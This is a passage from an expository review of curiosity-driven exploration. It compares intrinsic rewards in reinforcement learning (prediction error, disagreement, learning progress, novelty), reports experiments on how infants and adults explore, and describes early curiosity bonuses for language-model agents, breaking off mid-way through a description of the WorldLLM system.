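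RND also has problems in environments without a television. Once an agent had collected all the extrinsic reward it could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous moments are hard to reach and so stay rare in the agent's experience, which means the agent continues to receive an intrinsic reward for them.

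The same game has a puzzle with four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door but works only once, and the last room is behind two doors. The agent must therefore leave two easier doors shut, although opening them would bring an immediate reward. RND rarely solved this puzzle because it gave too little reward for saving a key. RND worked for exploring the consequences of short-term decisions but not for long-term plans.

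### Models that disagree

Deepak Pathak, Dhiraj Gandhi and Abhinav Gupta took a more direct approach to epistemic uncertainty in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019). Their agent trains several world models and seeks out places where their predictions differ. Hou and colleagues write the reward as

r = Varᵢ[fᵢ(s, a)],

where fᵢ is the prediction of model i and the variance is taken across the models. If three models predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for what will happen when the agent opens a door, the reward is 0.06. For a coin they have seen many times, all three predict about 0.5, so the reward is close to zero.

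The agent can calculate the disagreement reward before it acts, because the reward depends only on the current state and the action. Plan2Explore (2020) used this reward to plan towards states that the agent's world model had predicted but the agent had not yet visited.

Noise still attracts the agent until the models have trained on enough of it. Suppose a screen has 10,000 pixels, each 0 or 1 at random, and each model predicts the average of its own sample of n frames. The variance of their predictions is 0.25/n per pixel, or 2,500/n for the whole screen. After 1,000 frames, the bonus for the screen is still 2.5, about 40 times the bonus for the door. It falls below 0.06 only after about 42,000 frames. In Le and colleagues' maze, agents rewarded for disagreement also did worse than agents with no bonus.

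The models can also all make the same wrong prediction. The agent then has no incentive to test it, as with Schmidhuber's two betting modules.

### Subtracting the predicted noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues kept prediction error as the basis of the reward, but their network also predicts how noisy each outcome will be. Hou and colleagues give their formula as

r = ‖s′ − f(s, a)‖² − λΣ(s, a),

where Σ is the predicted variance and λ sets how much of it to subtract. For a coin with a prediction of 0.5, the error and the variance are both 0.25, so with λ = 1 the reward is zero. The setting matters most when there is a lot of noise. With λ = 0.9, the coin would earn 0.025 per toss, while the screen of 10,000 random pixels would earn 250 per frame.

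The network must learn the variance from its prediction errors, but those same errors may come from something it could still learn. In the earlier example of three levers, the first pull of the unlearned lever B gave an error of 0.25, the same as the coin. If the network learns to predict large errors on B before it learns to predict B itself, it will subtract the reward for a lever it could have learned to predict.

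Hou and colleagues measured how long the network takes to recognise noise. In their test, a picture of a 0 always led to the same picture, while a picture of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The rewards for both reached zero after about 400 steps. Until then the rewards differed, and for part of that time an agent would have preferred the random digits.

### Explaining the noise in hindsight

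In *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022), the world model predicts each outcome from the state, the action and Z, a summary of whatever the agent could not have foreseen. A second model extracts Z from the outcome after each transition. The reward adds the remaining prediction error to a measure of how much Z depends on the state and action, with a coefficient λ setting the balance. Both models are trained to reduce this sum, while the policy is trained to reach states where it is high.

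If the agent switches a television to a random channel, Z can contain the channel number. The world model can then predict the picture, so the agent stops earning a reward for watching it. Penalising Z for depending on the state and action is essential, because otherwise Z could copy the whole outcome. For example, if opening a door always reveals the same room, the room's appearance depends on the action, so it doesn't belong in Z and the world model has to learn it.

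The paper proves that, when λ is small enough, the reward is at least as large as the KL divergence of the model from the true dynamics. So when the reward reaches zero, the agent has nothing left to learn there. Ordinary prediction error does not guarantee this.

The condition on λ is strict. For one Gaussian observation, with a Z that doesn't depend on the state or action, it is λ ≤ 2eσ², where σ is the standard deviation that remains once Z is known. The limit on λ therefore shrinks as Z explains more of the noise, from 0.054 when σ is 0.1 to 0.00054 when σ is 0.01. Even with the guarantee, the agent can be distracted while Z is a poor summary, or get a large reward where little remains to be learned.

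### Learning progress in deep networks

Measuring learning progress avoids having to work out how much of a prediction error comes from noise and how much from ignorance. In 2017, Achiam and Sastry tried this by comparing a model with an earlier copy of itself. In *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (2020), Kim, Sano and colleagues compared the current model with a slowly updated average of its earlier versions.

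Hou and colleagues called their version Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM). It uses a world model f, which predicts the next observation, and an error model g. The error model learns how large the world model's error was before its latest update. The method measures error as the logarithm of the mean squared error over all parts of the observation, MSE for short, and the reward is

r = g(o, a) − log MSE(o′, f(o, a)),

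where o is the current observation, a the action and o′ the next observation. The system repeats these steps:

1. The agent acts, and the system calculates the current world model's log error on the outcome.
2. It stores the transition in a memory and the log error in a short queue, which held 100 entries in the maze experiment.
3. Once the queue is full, it calculates the reward and trains the policy on the sum of intrinsic and extrinsic reward.
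4. After a fixed number of steps, it trains the world model on the memory and the error model on the queue. The queue contains errors made before this update, so the error model now describes the previous world model.

Suppose the error model predicts a mean squared error of 0.04 when the agent opens a drawer, and the updated world model's actual error is 0.01. The reward is log(0.04/0.01) = 1.39. For a coin flip, the predicted and actual errors are both 0.25, so the reward is zero.

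The error model closely resembles Schmidhuber's 1991 confidence module. But Schmidhuber rewarded the change in the module's own output, while LPM compares the error model's prediction with the updated world model's actual error.

The logarithm makes progress comparable between small and large observations, because halving the error earns 0.69 however large the error is. It also means that a tiny improvement can earn as much as a large one. The model's squared error on lever B fell to a quarter of its previous value after each pull, so under LPM every pull would earn about 1.39 for as long as this continued, even after the error had become too small to matter. Under the earlier measure, the total reward from lever B could never exceed 0.25.

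#### The link to information gain

Hou and colleagues relate their reward to information gain about the model's parameters. They assume that observations equal the model's prediction plus Gaussian noise with the same variance everywhere, and that the log probability of the data is −c × log MSE plus a constant, where c is positive.

In the theory, the reward is the average log error under the old beliefs minus the log error of the new model. The proof combines two facts. If the new model is the one that fits the data best, it gives the data at least as high a log probability as the models in the new beliefs do on average. And the logarithm of an average probability is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. It follows that

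r ≥ IG/c,

which becomes r ≥ 2 × IG/n for n Gaussian observations. Under a further technical condition, the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero.

The paper calls the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but a lower bound doesn't show that more information always earns more reward. With n = 100, gains of 5 and 2 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) guarantee rewards of at least 0.1 and 0.04. The actual rewards could be 0.1 and 0.3, in which case the smaller gain would earn the larger reward.

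The theory also averages over many possible models, while the program has only one and averages its recent errors. According to a second theorem, this average is necessary because the reward could otherwise be negative when the agent had learned something. The proof requires an old model that fits the data better than the new one. That is impossible if the new model is the best fit, which Hou and colleagues say they choose in practice.

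The assumption of equal noise is a bigger limitation in practice, because a television makes one part of a room much noisier than the rest. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems are hard to analyse without the Gaussian assumption, so the evidence for the method is mainly experimental.

#### What robustness cost

In the digit test, LPM's rewards reached zero for both the fixed and the random pictures after about 150 steps, less than half as many as the method that subtracts the variance needed. The clearest comparison of exploration used MountainCar, a simulated car in a valley. The car's positions and speeds were divided into 100 bins. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. The table shows the percentage of bins each agent visited, averaged over five runs, with the reported spread.

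| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (LPM) | 76.5 ± 9.1 | 67.0 ± 14.6 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 ± 2.0 | 61.0 ± 5.0 |
| Distance from states seen in the episode (EDT) | 82.2 ± 13.6 | 53.5 ± 10.5 |
| Scaled distance between successive states (EME) | 89.2 ± 3.4 | 32.5 ± 11.3 |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 ± 14.5 | 28.0 ± 10.1 |
| Error minus predicted noise | 33.0 ± 12.3 | 13.2 ± 4.6 |
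| Error in inverse-model features | 90.9 ± 5.1 | 12.8 ± 3.2 |

LPM lost the least coverage when the noise was present, but it came fifth without noise. It scored 6 points higher than the ensemble with noise and 14.7 points lower without it. On these averages, LPM is a better choice than the ensemble only if the chance of noise is above 71%. The 6-point advantage is uncertain because LPM's results varied widely across only five runs.

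The noise was also concentrated in a single action that never helped the agent explore. This is a fair test of the television problem, but it doesn't show how well the methods work when useful actions have partly random results.

The results from a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit are less clear. Hou and colleagues write that LPM covered the most ground in all environments, visiting 1,347.6 places on average. But according to the caption to their results, EDT did best without noise, with 1,276.1. LPM's figures in the caption are 1,434.0 when a wall showed random pixels and 1,340.0 when a random photograph appeared if the agent stood idle. If 1,347.6 is the average over the three settings, LPM visited about 1,269 places without noise, slightly fewer than EDT.

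In the Atari game Space Invaders, LPM's score fell by 3.9% when idle actions produced random photographs, while EME lost its entire score. In Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game, LPM found rewards within 20 million steps, and RND needed more than 40 million. LPM did no better than inverse-model curiosity in a small grid world with deadly lava, which suggests that its advantage depends on the environment.

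### Is a falling loss a sign of learning?

All these measures of learning progress assume that a model's loss, the error it trains to reduce, falls when the model learns. In *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026) object that a network can change in useful ways while its loss stays flat, then improve abruptly. The loss can even rise temporarily before performance improves.

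A robot might have to predict whether a lamp will light, which depends on a hidden rule about six switches. Its model could be right only half the time for 10,000 trials and then learn the rule within the next 500. A reward for falling loss would be zero for the first 10,000 trials, as it would be for predicting coin flips, so the robot would probably move on before learning the rule. The regional measures of progress in Oudeyer's robots had the same weakness.

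Blad and colleagues therefore measure changes in the model's parameters. A gradient shows how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss, and momentum is a running average of recent gradients. Their reward is

r = (1/√d) × Σᵢ |gᵢmᵢ/sᵢ|,

where d is the number of parameters, gᵢ is the new observation's gradient for parameter i, mᵢ is the momentum and sᵢ is a scale that keeps parameters with large gradients from dominating.

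Suppose a model has one parameter, its prediction p, and trains on squared error. At p = 0.5, a coin produces a gradient of −1 or +1 with equal probability, so the momentum and the reward stay near zero. Lever B always pushes the prediction up, so its gradients accumulate in the momentum and produce a reward. Schmidhuber's 1991 network H applied the same principle to changes in the model's output.

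To test the measure, Blad and colleagues let an agent choose which groups of images a classifier would train on. In one version, they scrambled the labels once, so the classifier could still memorise them. In the second version, they drew new random labels each time an image appeared, except in a group with only one label. The table shows the classifier's loss over all of training, averaged over 20 runs, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs (CIFAR-10). Choosing images evenly scores 1.00, and lower is better.

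| Reward | Digits, fixed labels | Photographs, fixed labels | Digits, noisy labels | Photographs, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.13 | 1.23 |
| Change in loss | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Gradient-momentum coupling | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Noise did not harm the new reward as it did prediction error, but the new reward was hardly better than choosing images evenly. When there was no noise, prediction error did best and the more robust reward explored less well, as in MountainCar.

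The results were better when the new reward replaced prediction error in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which uses inverse-model features. The agent had to pass through a chain of two to six rooms while seeing only a small area in front of it. When it turned, it saw things that no model could have predicted from the previous view. With six rooms, the agent rewarded for prediction error spent most of its steps turning and did little better than an agent without curiosity, while the agent with the new reward solved the task.

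These experiments don't test the original objection. Blad and colleagues acknowledge that their reward ranked the groups of images in the same order as a reward for changes in loss, so there was no case where the loss stayed flat while the model learned. They also concede that steady changes in a model's parameters may never help with the task. The objection identifies a real weakness in loss-based measures, but momentum has not yet been shown to fix it.

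### Bonuses in ordinary games

Resistance to noise is useful only if curiosity itself helps. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) compared several bonuses using the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, a stronger successor to DQN. On five of six games that researchers considered hard to explore, the bonuses did no better than ε-greedy.

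Their fuller study, *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021), tested RND, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and an older method called pseudo-counts. Pseudo-counts use a model that gives each state a probability ρ, which rises to ρ′ when the model trains on that state once more. The estimated number of past visits and the reward are

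N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ) and r = 1/√N.

If one visit in 100 was to a given state, ρ is 0.01, and another visit raises it to 2/101. The formula then gives N = 1, the correct count. The reward for a state with a count of 100 would be a tenth as large.

On Montezuma's Revenge, RND and pseudo-counts both averaged close to 5,000 points after 200 million frames, far more than ε-greedy, while the Intrinsic Curiosity Module did only slightly better than ε-greedy. On the other hard games, none of the bonuses had a visible advantage, and ε-greedy clearly did best on Gravitar. Across 60 Atari games, the bonuses helped on a few and did about as much harm on others.

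Ali Taïga and colleagues tested whether the bonuses had performed poorly because of their settings or because of too little training. Researchers usually chose the settings on Montezuma's Revenge, so the team tuned RND and pseudo-counts on five other games, but this didn't change the overall result. The team also trained agents for a billion frames on the hard games, and the extra data didn't help. They concluded that stronger learning algorithms might explain much of the reported progress, because researchers had called these games hard after an older algorithm failed on them.

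The results from Ali Taïga and colleagues conflict with the large gains that Burda and colleagues reported for RND on Venture and Private Eye. The learning algorithm may be part of the reason, since PPO without a bonus scored almost nothing on these games. The original version of RND also estimated intrinsic and extrinsic returns separately, while Ali Taïga and colleagues tested only its bonus. Their results show that adding a bonus to a good agent is often not enough, but they don't rule out larger gains from a system designed around the bonus.

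The games in these tests had some noise, because they repeated the previous action a quarter of the time. This may have hurt the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, but it doesn't explain why RND and pseudo-counts failed to help on most games.

A later comparison is more favourable. *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* (2023) reports superhuman scores for a novelty bonus called RECODE on all eight hard Atari games it tested, averaged over six runs. The paper compared bonuses while keeping the agent's architecture and state representation fixed. This makes better state representations a plausible route to useful bonuses. But the games did not repeat actions at random, so the result provides little evidence about noise, and comparing bonuses doesn't show how well the same agent would do without one.

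### Losing track of what is left to explore

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) suggested another reason curious agents fail, which it called detachment. Suppose an agent starts between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, then wanders into the east maze by chance and explores all of it. The route back to the unexplored half is now familiar, so following it earns little intrinsic reward. The agent has probably also forgotten the way, because its network's recent training was all in the east maze.

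This problem can occur without noise, and it can affect any reward that disappears as the agent learns, including learning progress. In principle, the agent could learn that a distant place is worth returning to, but *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) explains that it is hard to keep an accurate value for a place the agent no longer visits.

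A related problem is derailment, where random actions stop the agent from returning to a promising place. If the route takes 100 exact steps and the agent makes a random mistake on 1% of them, it arrives 37% of the time. With mistakes on 5% of its steps, it arrives 0.6% of the time. *First return, then explore* (2020) points out that taking fewer random actions also reduces exploration after the agent arrives.

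Go-Explore avoids both problems by keeping an archive of places and the routes to them. It chooses a place, returns there without exploring on the way, and then acts at random. It can count screens as the same place if they match after being shrunk to 11 by 8 pixels with a few shades of grey. This version averaged 43,763 points on Montezuma's Revenge, while the best earlier methods based on intrinsic motivation averaged around 11,500.

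Ecoffet and colleagues present detachment as a hypothesis about what caused the earlier failures, and the score doesn't prove it. Their program changed several things at once. It could also train in a deterministic version of the game and return to a place by restoring a saved state, which removes much of the difficulty.

*First Go, then Post-Explore* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2022) tested one of these changes on its own by comparing the same algorithm with and without exploration after reaching a goal. The added exploration helped agents reach more varied states and perform better in mazes and simulated control tasks. This supports exploring from the edge of what the agent knows, but it doesn't test whether agents without an archive had lost track of that edge.

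## Experiments on what people and infants choose to explore

Several rewards that engineers gave machines began as guesses about human curiosity, including Berlyne's idea that people prefer intermediate novelty. Psychologists and neuroscientists have since fitted similar formulas to what infants look at and what adults choose to do. Their results depend heavily on the task, because each experiment makes some of these rewards easier to pursue than others.

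### Infants who look away

In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed animations to 42 infants aged seven to eight months. In each animation, a patterned screen rose repeatedly to reveal either a toy or nothing, and the probability of a toy varied between animations. Each animation ran until the infant looked away for a full second.

Infants can't report what they expect, so the researchers modeled their expectations with an ideal learner. It starts with one imaginary observation of each outcome and then counts what happens. If the toy has appeared four times out of four, the learner assigns a probability of 5/6 to it appearing again. Another appearance would have a surprisal of 0.26 bits, and an empty space would have 2.58 bits.

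Infants were most likely to look away from events with very low or very high surprisal, and least likely at about 1.25 bits, a probability of 42%. The effect was small and barely significant. Infants were about 5% more likely to look away from an event whose surprisal was one standard deviation from the average. In a second experiment, 30 infants watched objects pop out of three boxes. The corresponding increase was 43% when surprisal was calculated with a learner that predicted each object from the one before it.

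This pattern fits Oudeyer and Kaplan's reward for intermediate novelty, which can keep a learner tossing a coin. A toy that appears at random half the time would also stay close to the infants' preferred value, but an infant seeking information would lose interest after learning how often it appears. Kidd and colleagues did not fit a model of learning progress, but they tested whether looking away depended on the ideal learner's remaining uncertainty about the probabilities and found no clear effect.

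In *Infants tailor their attention to maximize learning*, Poli, Serino and colleagues (2020) studied whether learning progress, among other factors, influences the attention of eight-month-olds. They used a model of an ideal learner to calculate how surprising each event was, how predictable the sequence was and how much progress the learner made on it. All three measures helped to explain how quickly the infants moved their eyes, how long they looked and how long they stayed with a sequence.

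### Toys that break the rules

Stahl and Feigenson (2015), in *Observing the unexpected enhances infants’ learning and exploration*, tested 110 infants aged 11 months. Some saw an apparently impossible event, such as a toy passing through a wall, and others saw a nearly identical but possible event. The infants learned more effectively about toys that had seemed to do something impossible, and explored them more. According to Smithsonian Magazine, they banged a car that had seemed to pass through a wall and dropped one that had seemed to roll across a gap.

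These results seem to conflict with Kidd and colleagues' finding that infants turn away from high surprisal, since an impossible event is extremely surprising. This may be because the infants here could handle and test the toys, whereas those in Kidd and colleagues' study could only watch. A toy that breaks a reliable rule may also offer more to learn than an unlikely event in an arbitrary sequence. The behaviour is therefore consistent with a reward for either surprise or information gain, and the experiment did not compare formal models of the two.

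The results are harder to explain by novelty alone. Perez and Feigenson (2022) recount that infants who had seen the violation mostly explored the toy involved, although it was already familiar. They also describe an experiment by Sim and Xu with 13-month-olds, in which an experimenter drew balls of mixed colours from one box and balls of a single colour from another, though both boxes held many colours. The infants later spent more time touching and reaching into the box that had produced the single colour.

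### Four families of monsters

Adults can choose their own activities, which allows a more direct test. Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb (2014) studied free choice among games of varying difficulty. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) included an activity that nobody could learn. They analysed data from 382 adults who played an online game with four families of cartoon monsters. On each turn, the player saw a member of one family, guessed which of two foods it liked and learned whether the guess was right. After 15 practice turns with each family, players had 250 turns in which they could choose any family.

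The researchers told 196 of the players to learn about all four families and to expect a test. The other 186 had no such goal. All players received $1, whatever their performance. The table shows how they divided their turns.

| What determined the food | Told to learn | No learning goal |
|---|---|---|
| The only feature that varied | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| One of two features that varied | 19.3% | 21.4% |
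| A combination of two features | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Chance | 36.9% | 23.4% |

The players with a learning goal spent more than a third of their turns on the random family. This resembles the noisy-television problem, but the players had reason to persist because they expected a test on that family and nobody had told them it was random.

Ten and colleagues then modelled each player's choices by giving every family a value,

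U = w_PC × PC + w_LP × LP.

PC is the share of correct guesses in the player's last 15 turns with that family. LP, or learning progress, is the difference in that share between the earlier and later parts of those turns. The model chooses families with higher values more often, and the weights on PC and LP differ from player to player. The models compared with it used only PC, only LP or random choice.

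The model with both terms fitted best for 71% of the players with a learning goal and 74% of the others, even after a penalty for having an extra weight to fit. Among players whose choices depended mainly on one term, 64% of those who followed progress mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who preferred families with low scores. The players who preferred low scores increasingly chose the random family after about turn 80.

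The weight on learning progress could be negative as well as positive, so a better fit doesn't show that most people seek progress. On a normalised scale, this weight averaged 0.06 with a learning goal and 0.08 without one, but its standard deviation was about 0.64, so many players probably tended to leave families where they were making progress. *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration* makes the related point that group averages can hide the mechanisms behind individual choices.

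The model also can't represent a preference for intermediate scores through PC alone, because a family's value rises or falls steadily with PC. A player who enjoys being right about 75% of the time could therefore look like one who seeks progress, since scores pass through 75% as they rise.

### Why the models are hard to tell apart

People seeking intermediate difficulty, learning progress or information gain would often choose the same activity. Suppose a player has mastered one game and is improving from 65% to 75% correct on another, while a third game is guessing fair coin tosses. Anyone who seeks progress, information or a success rate of 75% will choose the second game. *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* likewise notes that people may prefer medium complexity because it is the most learnable.

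The random monsters don't fully solve this problem. Players got about half of those guesses right, so someone who wanted to be right 75% of the time would avoid them too. Other activities would separate the motives better:

| Activity | Intermediate difficulty | Learning progress | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A game improving from 65% to 75% correct | Attractive | Attractive | Attractive |
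| A familiar coin that lands heads 75% of the time | Attractive | Neutral | Neutral |
| A mastered game whose rule has just been reversed | Unattractive | Unattractive | Attractive |

A player who always guesses heads is right 75% of the time with the biased coin but never improves. When the rule of a mastered game is reversed, the player's score drops sharply, so progress is negative, but the player's beliefs about the game change a great deal, which counts as information gain.

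The last comparison depends on how researchers define progress. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue for a formula that uses the size of a change, regardless of its direction. Under this definition, the reversed game would also attract someone seeking progress. They call for new experiments to distinguish between the competing definitions.

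People may also respond to progress they expect, not just progress they have made. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* cites work by Liquin and Lombrozo, who found that people may become curious partly because they expect to learn from exploring further. They can expect this before their scores change, so a model that uses only recent scores would not account for it.

Even a clear preference for intermediate uncertainty would not show what mechanism produces it. In *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, Dubey and Griffiths argue that curiosity helps people make their knowledge as useful as possible. Their theory predicts that whether people prefer high or moderate uncertainty depends on the causal structure of the environment, and their experiments support this. For example, a student facing a test in which every word is equally likely to appear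 should study the least familiar words, while a traveller may do better to study half-known words that come up often.

*Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* reports that people approached uncertainty up to a point but avoided it when it was particularly high. Limited mental capacity is another possible explanation for this pattern, because someone who avoids high uncertainty when overloaded could appear to be seeking an ideal difficulty.

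### Novelty on the way to a goal

*Novelty is not surprise* tested 12 adults in a maze of ten pictures and a goal picture. Each picture except the goal had four buttons that led to other pictures or did nothing. On seven of the pictures, one button led closer to the goal and two led to trap pictures, where participants had to start again. Participants needed 118 button presses on average to find the goal, compared with about 10,000 for someone pressing at random. They got better at avoiding the traps before they first reached the goal.

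The study compared 13 models of participants' choices. Before participants first found the goal, the best model, a novelty-seeking one, correctly predicted 51% of their button presses, compared with 25% expected by chance. The best surprise-seeking model predicted 46%, and the best model that started with overly high values for untried actions predicted 36%.

Surprise still mattered for learning. After five rounds, the researchers swapped two pictures without telling the participants, who adapted quickly. To reproduce this, the model had to learn more than eight times faster from highly surprising events than from expected ones. In this model, surprise leads people to revise what they know, while novelty draws them to places they have rarely visited.

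Seeking novelty was a good strategy in the maze, because the pictures closest to the goal were the ones people had seen least. Each button always had the same effect, apart from the unannounced swap, so the experiment could not show whether people would keep seeking novelty in a permanently random environment.

### Fifty random pictures

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (titled *The curse of optimism* in an earlier preprint), added a random region to a similar maze. The path to the goal had six pictures, and two trap pictures sent people back to the start. At the fourth picture on the path, one of the three buttons led to one of 50 other pictures at random. From each of these, one button always led back to the path, and the other two led to another of the 50 at random.

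Participants had to find a goal five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the chance of reaching two of them was about one in 100 million. Everyone therefore found the same goal every time. Its value varied between participants, so some had already found the best reward, while others had reason to hope for a better one.

The random region separates rewards that would otherwise agree. Suppose someone has learned the layout thoroughly and has spent half of all steps in the random region, spread evenly over its 50 pictures. Another 10% of the steps were at one picture on the path. The study defines novelty as minus the logarithm of a picture's share of all visits, which gives these rewards:

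| Reward | Familiar picture on the path | Picture in the random region |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.3 bits | 6.6 bits |
| Surprisal | 0 bits | 5.6 bits |
| Information gain | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |

The random region stays novel because visits are spread across 50 pictures, so each one remains rare. Only someone who seeks information loses interest in it. Novelty and surprise differ on the path, where a rarely visited picture can be novel but predictable.

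The researchers analysed 57 adults. The 21 who kept finding the 2-franc goal searched longest and spent the most time in the random region, and their searches did not get shorter from the second round to the fifth. Some of the 17 who had found the 4-franc goal also kept exploring the region, although they could not hope for a larger reward. Poor memory doesn't easily explain this, because when participants drew a map afterwards, at least 75% of them correctly drew each link on the way from the traps to the last picture before the goal.

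Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted four models to two thirds of the participants at a time and tested them on the rest. One model rewarded only money, and the other three each added a reward for either novelty, surprise or information gain. Novelty best explained the choices of most participants, followed by information gain. Novelty also came first in each of the three groups. The novelty model predicted more than 40% of choices in the first round and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% expected by chance.

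This is good evidence that people can keep returning to a random place, but it is less clear that they did so out of curiosity. People who had found only 2 francs had good reason to look for another goal in the pictures they had visited least. The 4-franc group is a better test of curiosity, but it was small and only some of its members explored much.

The comparison with information gain also depends on how people generalise. The region has 100 buttons with random effects, two for each picture. Someone who treated each button as a separate problem would keep gaining information for a long time, since trying every button ten times would take 1,000 presses, but someone who realised that the buttons all worked alike could lose interest much sooner. Modirshanechi and colleagues regard their winning model, which has 27 free parameters, as a summary of the data that may not reflect how people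 think.

The researchers also point out that pressing these buttons is more like changing television channels than watching static. People may find static dull and still keep changing channels. They compare this to endless scrolling on social media, although their experiment didn't test scrolling.

### When people can seek both novelty and progress

Learning progress helped to explain people's choices in the monster game, while novelty explained them in the picture maze. This difference is less surprising because the two tasks favoured different motives. Players of the monster game soon knew all four families, and the feedback on each guess let them judge whether they were improving. In the maze, the random region offered 50 pictures but no measure of improvement.

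*Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) examined both motives in the same task. Participants moved freely between environments with noisy but learnable sequences of events. They were more likely to stay where they were making more progress. When they left, their choice of the next environment depended on how much progress they expected to make there and how new it looked.

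Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, found a similar combination in 102 children. In a touchscreen game, the children guessed where characters were hiding and could switch characters whenever they liked. They preferred characters that were newer to them and offered more learning progress. Children with a stronger interest in progress also learned better, but this correlation doesn't show that the interest caused the learning. The characters followed predictable, though noisy, patterns, so the game did not test whether an interest in progress would keep children away from pure noise.

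## Curiosity in language-model agents, 2025 to 2026

Psychologists have to infer which reward people follow from the choices they make, but the designer of a curious agent can choose its reward. In 2025 and 2026, several groups, including Oudeyer's, tried earlier curiosity rewards on agents that run on large language models. Schmidhuber and others replied that most such agents are not curious.

### What changes when the agent is a language model

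A language model reads a text, called its context, and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. An agent built on such a model writes a command, receives the result as more text and continues from the longer context. Training sets the model's weights, which ordinarily stay fixed during use, however much the agent observes.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways language-model agents differ from earlier curious agents. The environment may be a codebase or a scientific literature, which has no clearly defined set of states. The actions are sentences and tool calls instead of a few movements. The agent starts with a great deal of prior knowledge. Nobody has settled what it should predict, whereas a robot could predict its next sensor readings.

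Prior knowledge makes learning harder to measure. An agent that correctly predicts that a program will crash without its configuration file may have worked this out from the code in front of it, or it may have seen thousands of similar programs in training. Only the first is learning from this environment, and to detect it a researcher would have to compare the agent's predictions before and after it read the code.

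Counting visits to states also becomes difficult. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried to reward a language model for rare answers to maths problems. They converted each answer into a list of numbers, sorted the lists into cells and counted the answers in each cell. Most answers fell into the same cell or neighbouring ones, so the counts hardly distinguished one line of reasoning from another.

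### A bonus for unlikely answers

Dai and colleagues then turned to the model's own probabilities. In their training method, the model answers a maths problem, a program checks the answer, and reinforcement learning makes successful answers more likely. Models trained this way often settle too early on a few ways of reasoning. To counter this, Dai and colleagues add a bonus for an answer o with T tokens to a question q:

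B = −(1/T) × Σ log π(oₜ | q, o₁ … oₜ₋₁),

where π is the model's probability for each token. B is the average surprisal of the answer. (They call it perplexity, but strictly it is the logarithm of perplexity.)

A model could collect this bonus by writing strange answers instead of correct ones, so the method limits the bonus to a fraction of the reward r for correctness:

r_total = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, αB),

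where ω sets the weight of the bonus, κ its limit and α its scale. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with ω = α = 1 and κ = 4.

| Answer | Confident (B = 0.05) | Unsure (B = 0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.05 | 1.20 |
| Wrong | −0.95 | −0.80 |

The model's reward is highest for a correct answer that it was unlikely to give, and lowest for a confident mistake. The reward for a wrong answer can't exceed −0.75, however unlikely the answer was. Confident mistakes are penalized more only because wrong answers have a negative base reward. If the base reward were 0, the limit would remove their bonus completely.

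The bonus raised the average score of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on four maths benchmarks from 48.2% to 50.6%. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 41.9% to 48.5%. When the bonus had a constant weight throughout training, the average remained at 48.2%. The best result came from a bonus that was strong early on and later stopped abruptly. The bonus also kept the model more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, a difference that disappeared during training without it.

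A second bonus in the same paper uses a critic, a network that estimates how much reward an unfinished answer will bring. The critic has several output heads, each trained on a different sample of answers, and the bonus is the standard deviation of their estimates. With 16 heads, the average score rose from 46.5% to 48.6%. The bonus resembles the reward for disagreement between world models, but it measures disagreement about expected reward rather than about what will happen next.

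Neither bonus measures surprise about an environment. A model that wrote random digits would have an average surprisal of about 2.3 per token (the natural logarithm of 10) for as long as it continued, but it would learn nothing. The limit and the declining weight reduce this problem but do not remove it.

### Revising written hypotheses

Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *WorldLLM*, built an agent that does predict its environment. Their world model is a language model called the Statistician, and it improves by reading better hypotheses, not by changing its weights. A second part, the Scientist, is the same language model with a different prompt. The third, the Experimenter, is a small conventional neural network that chooses the actions. The system repeats these steps:

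1. The Experimenter acts, and the system records 150 transitions.
2. The Statistician reads the current hypotheses, the state and the action, and gives a probability to what happened. The sum of the log probabilities is the score of the hypotheses.
3. The Scientist reads the transitions, including those that the hypotheses predicted worst, and proposes a new set of hypotheses.
4. The system accepts the new set if it scores higher. If it scores lower, the system accepts it with a probability that falls as the gap grows, for example 14% for a gap of 2. It makes five proposals per round.
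5. The Experimenter trains on an intrinsic reward calculated from the Statistician's predictions.

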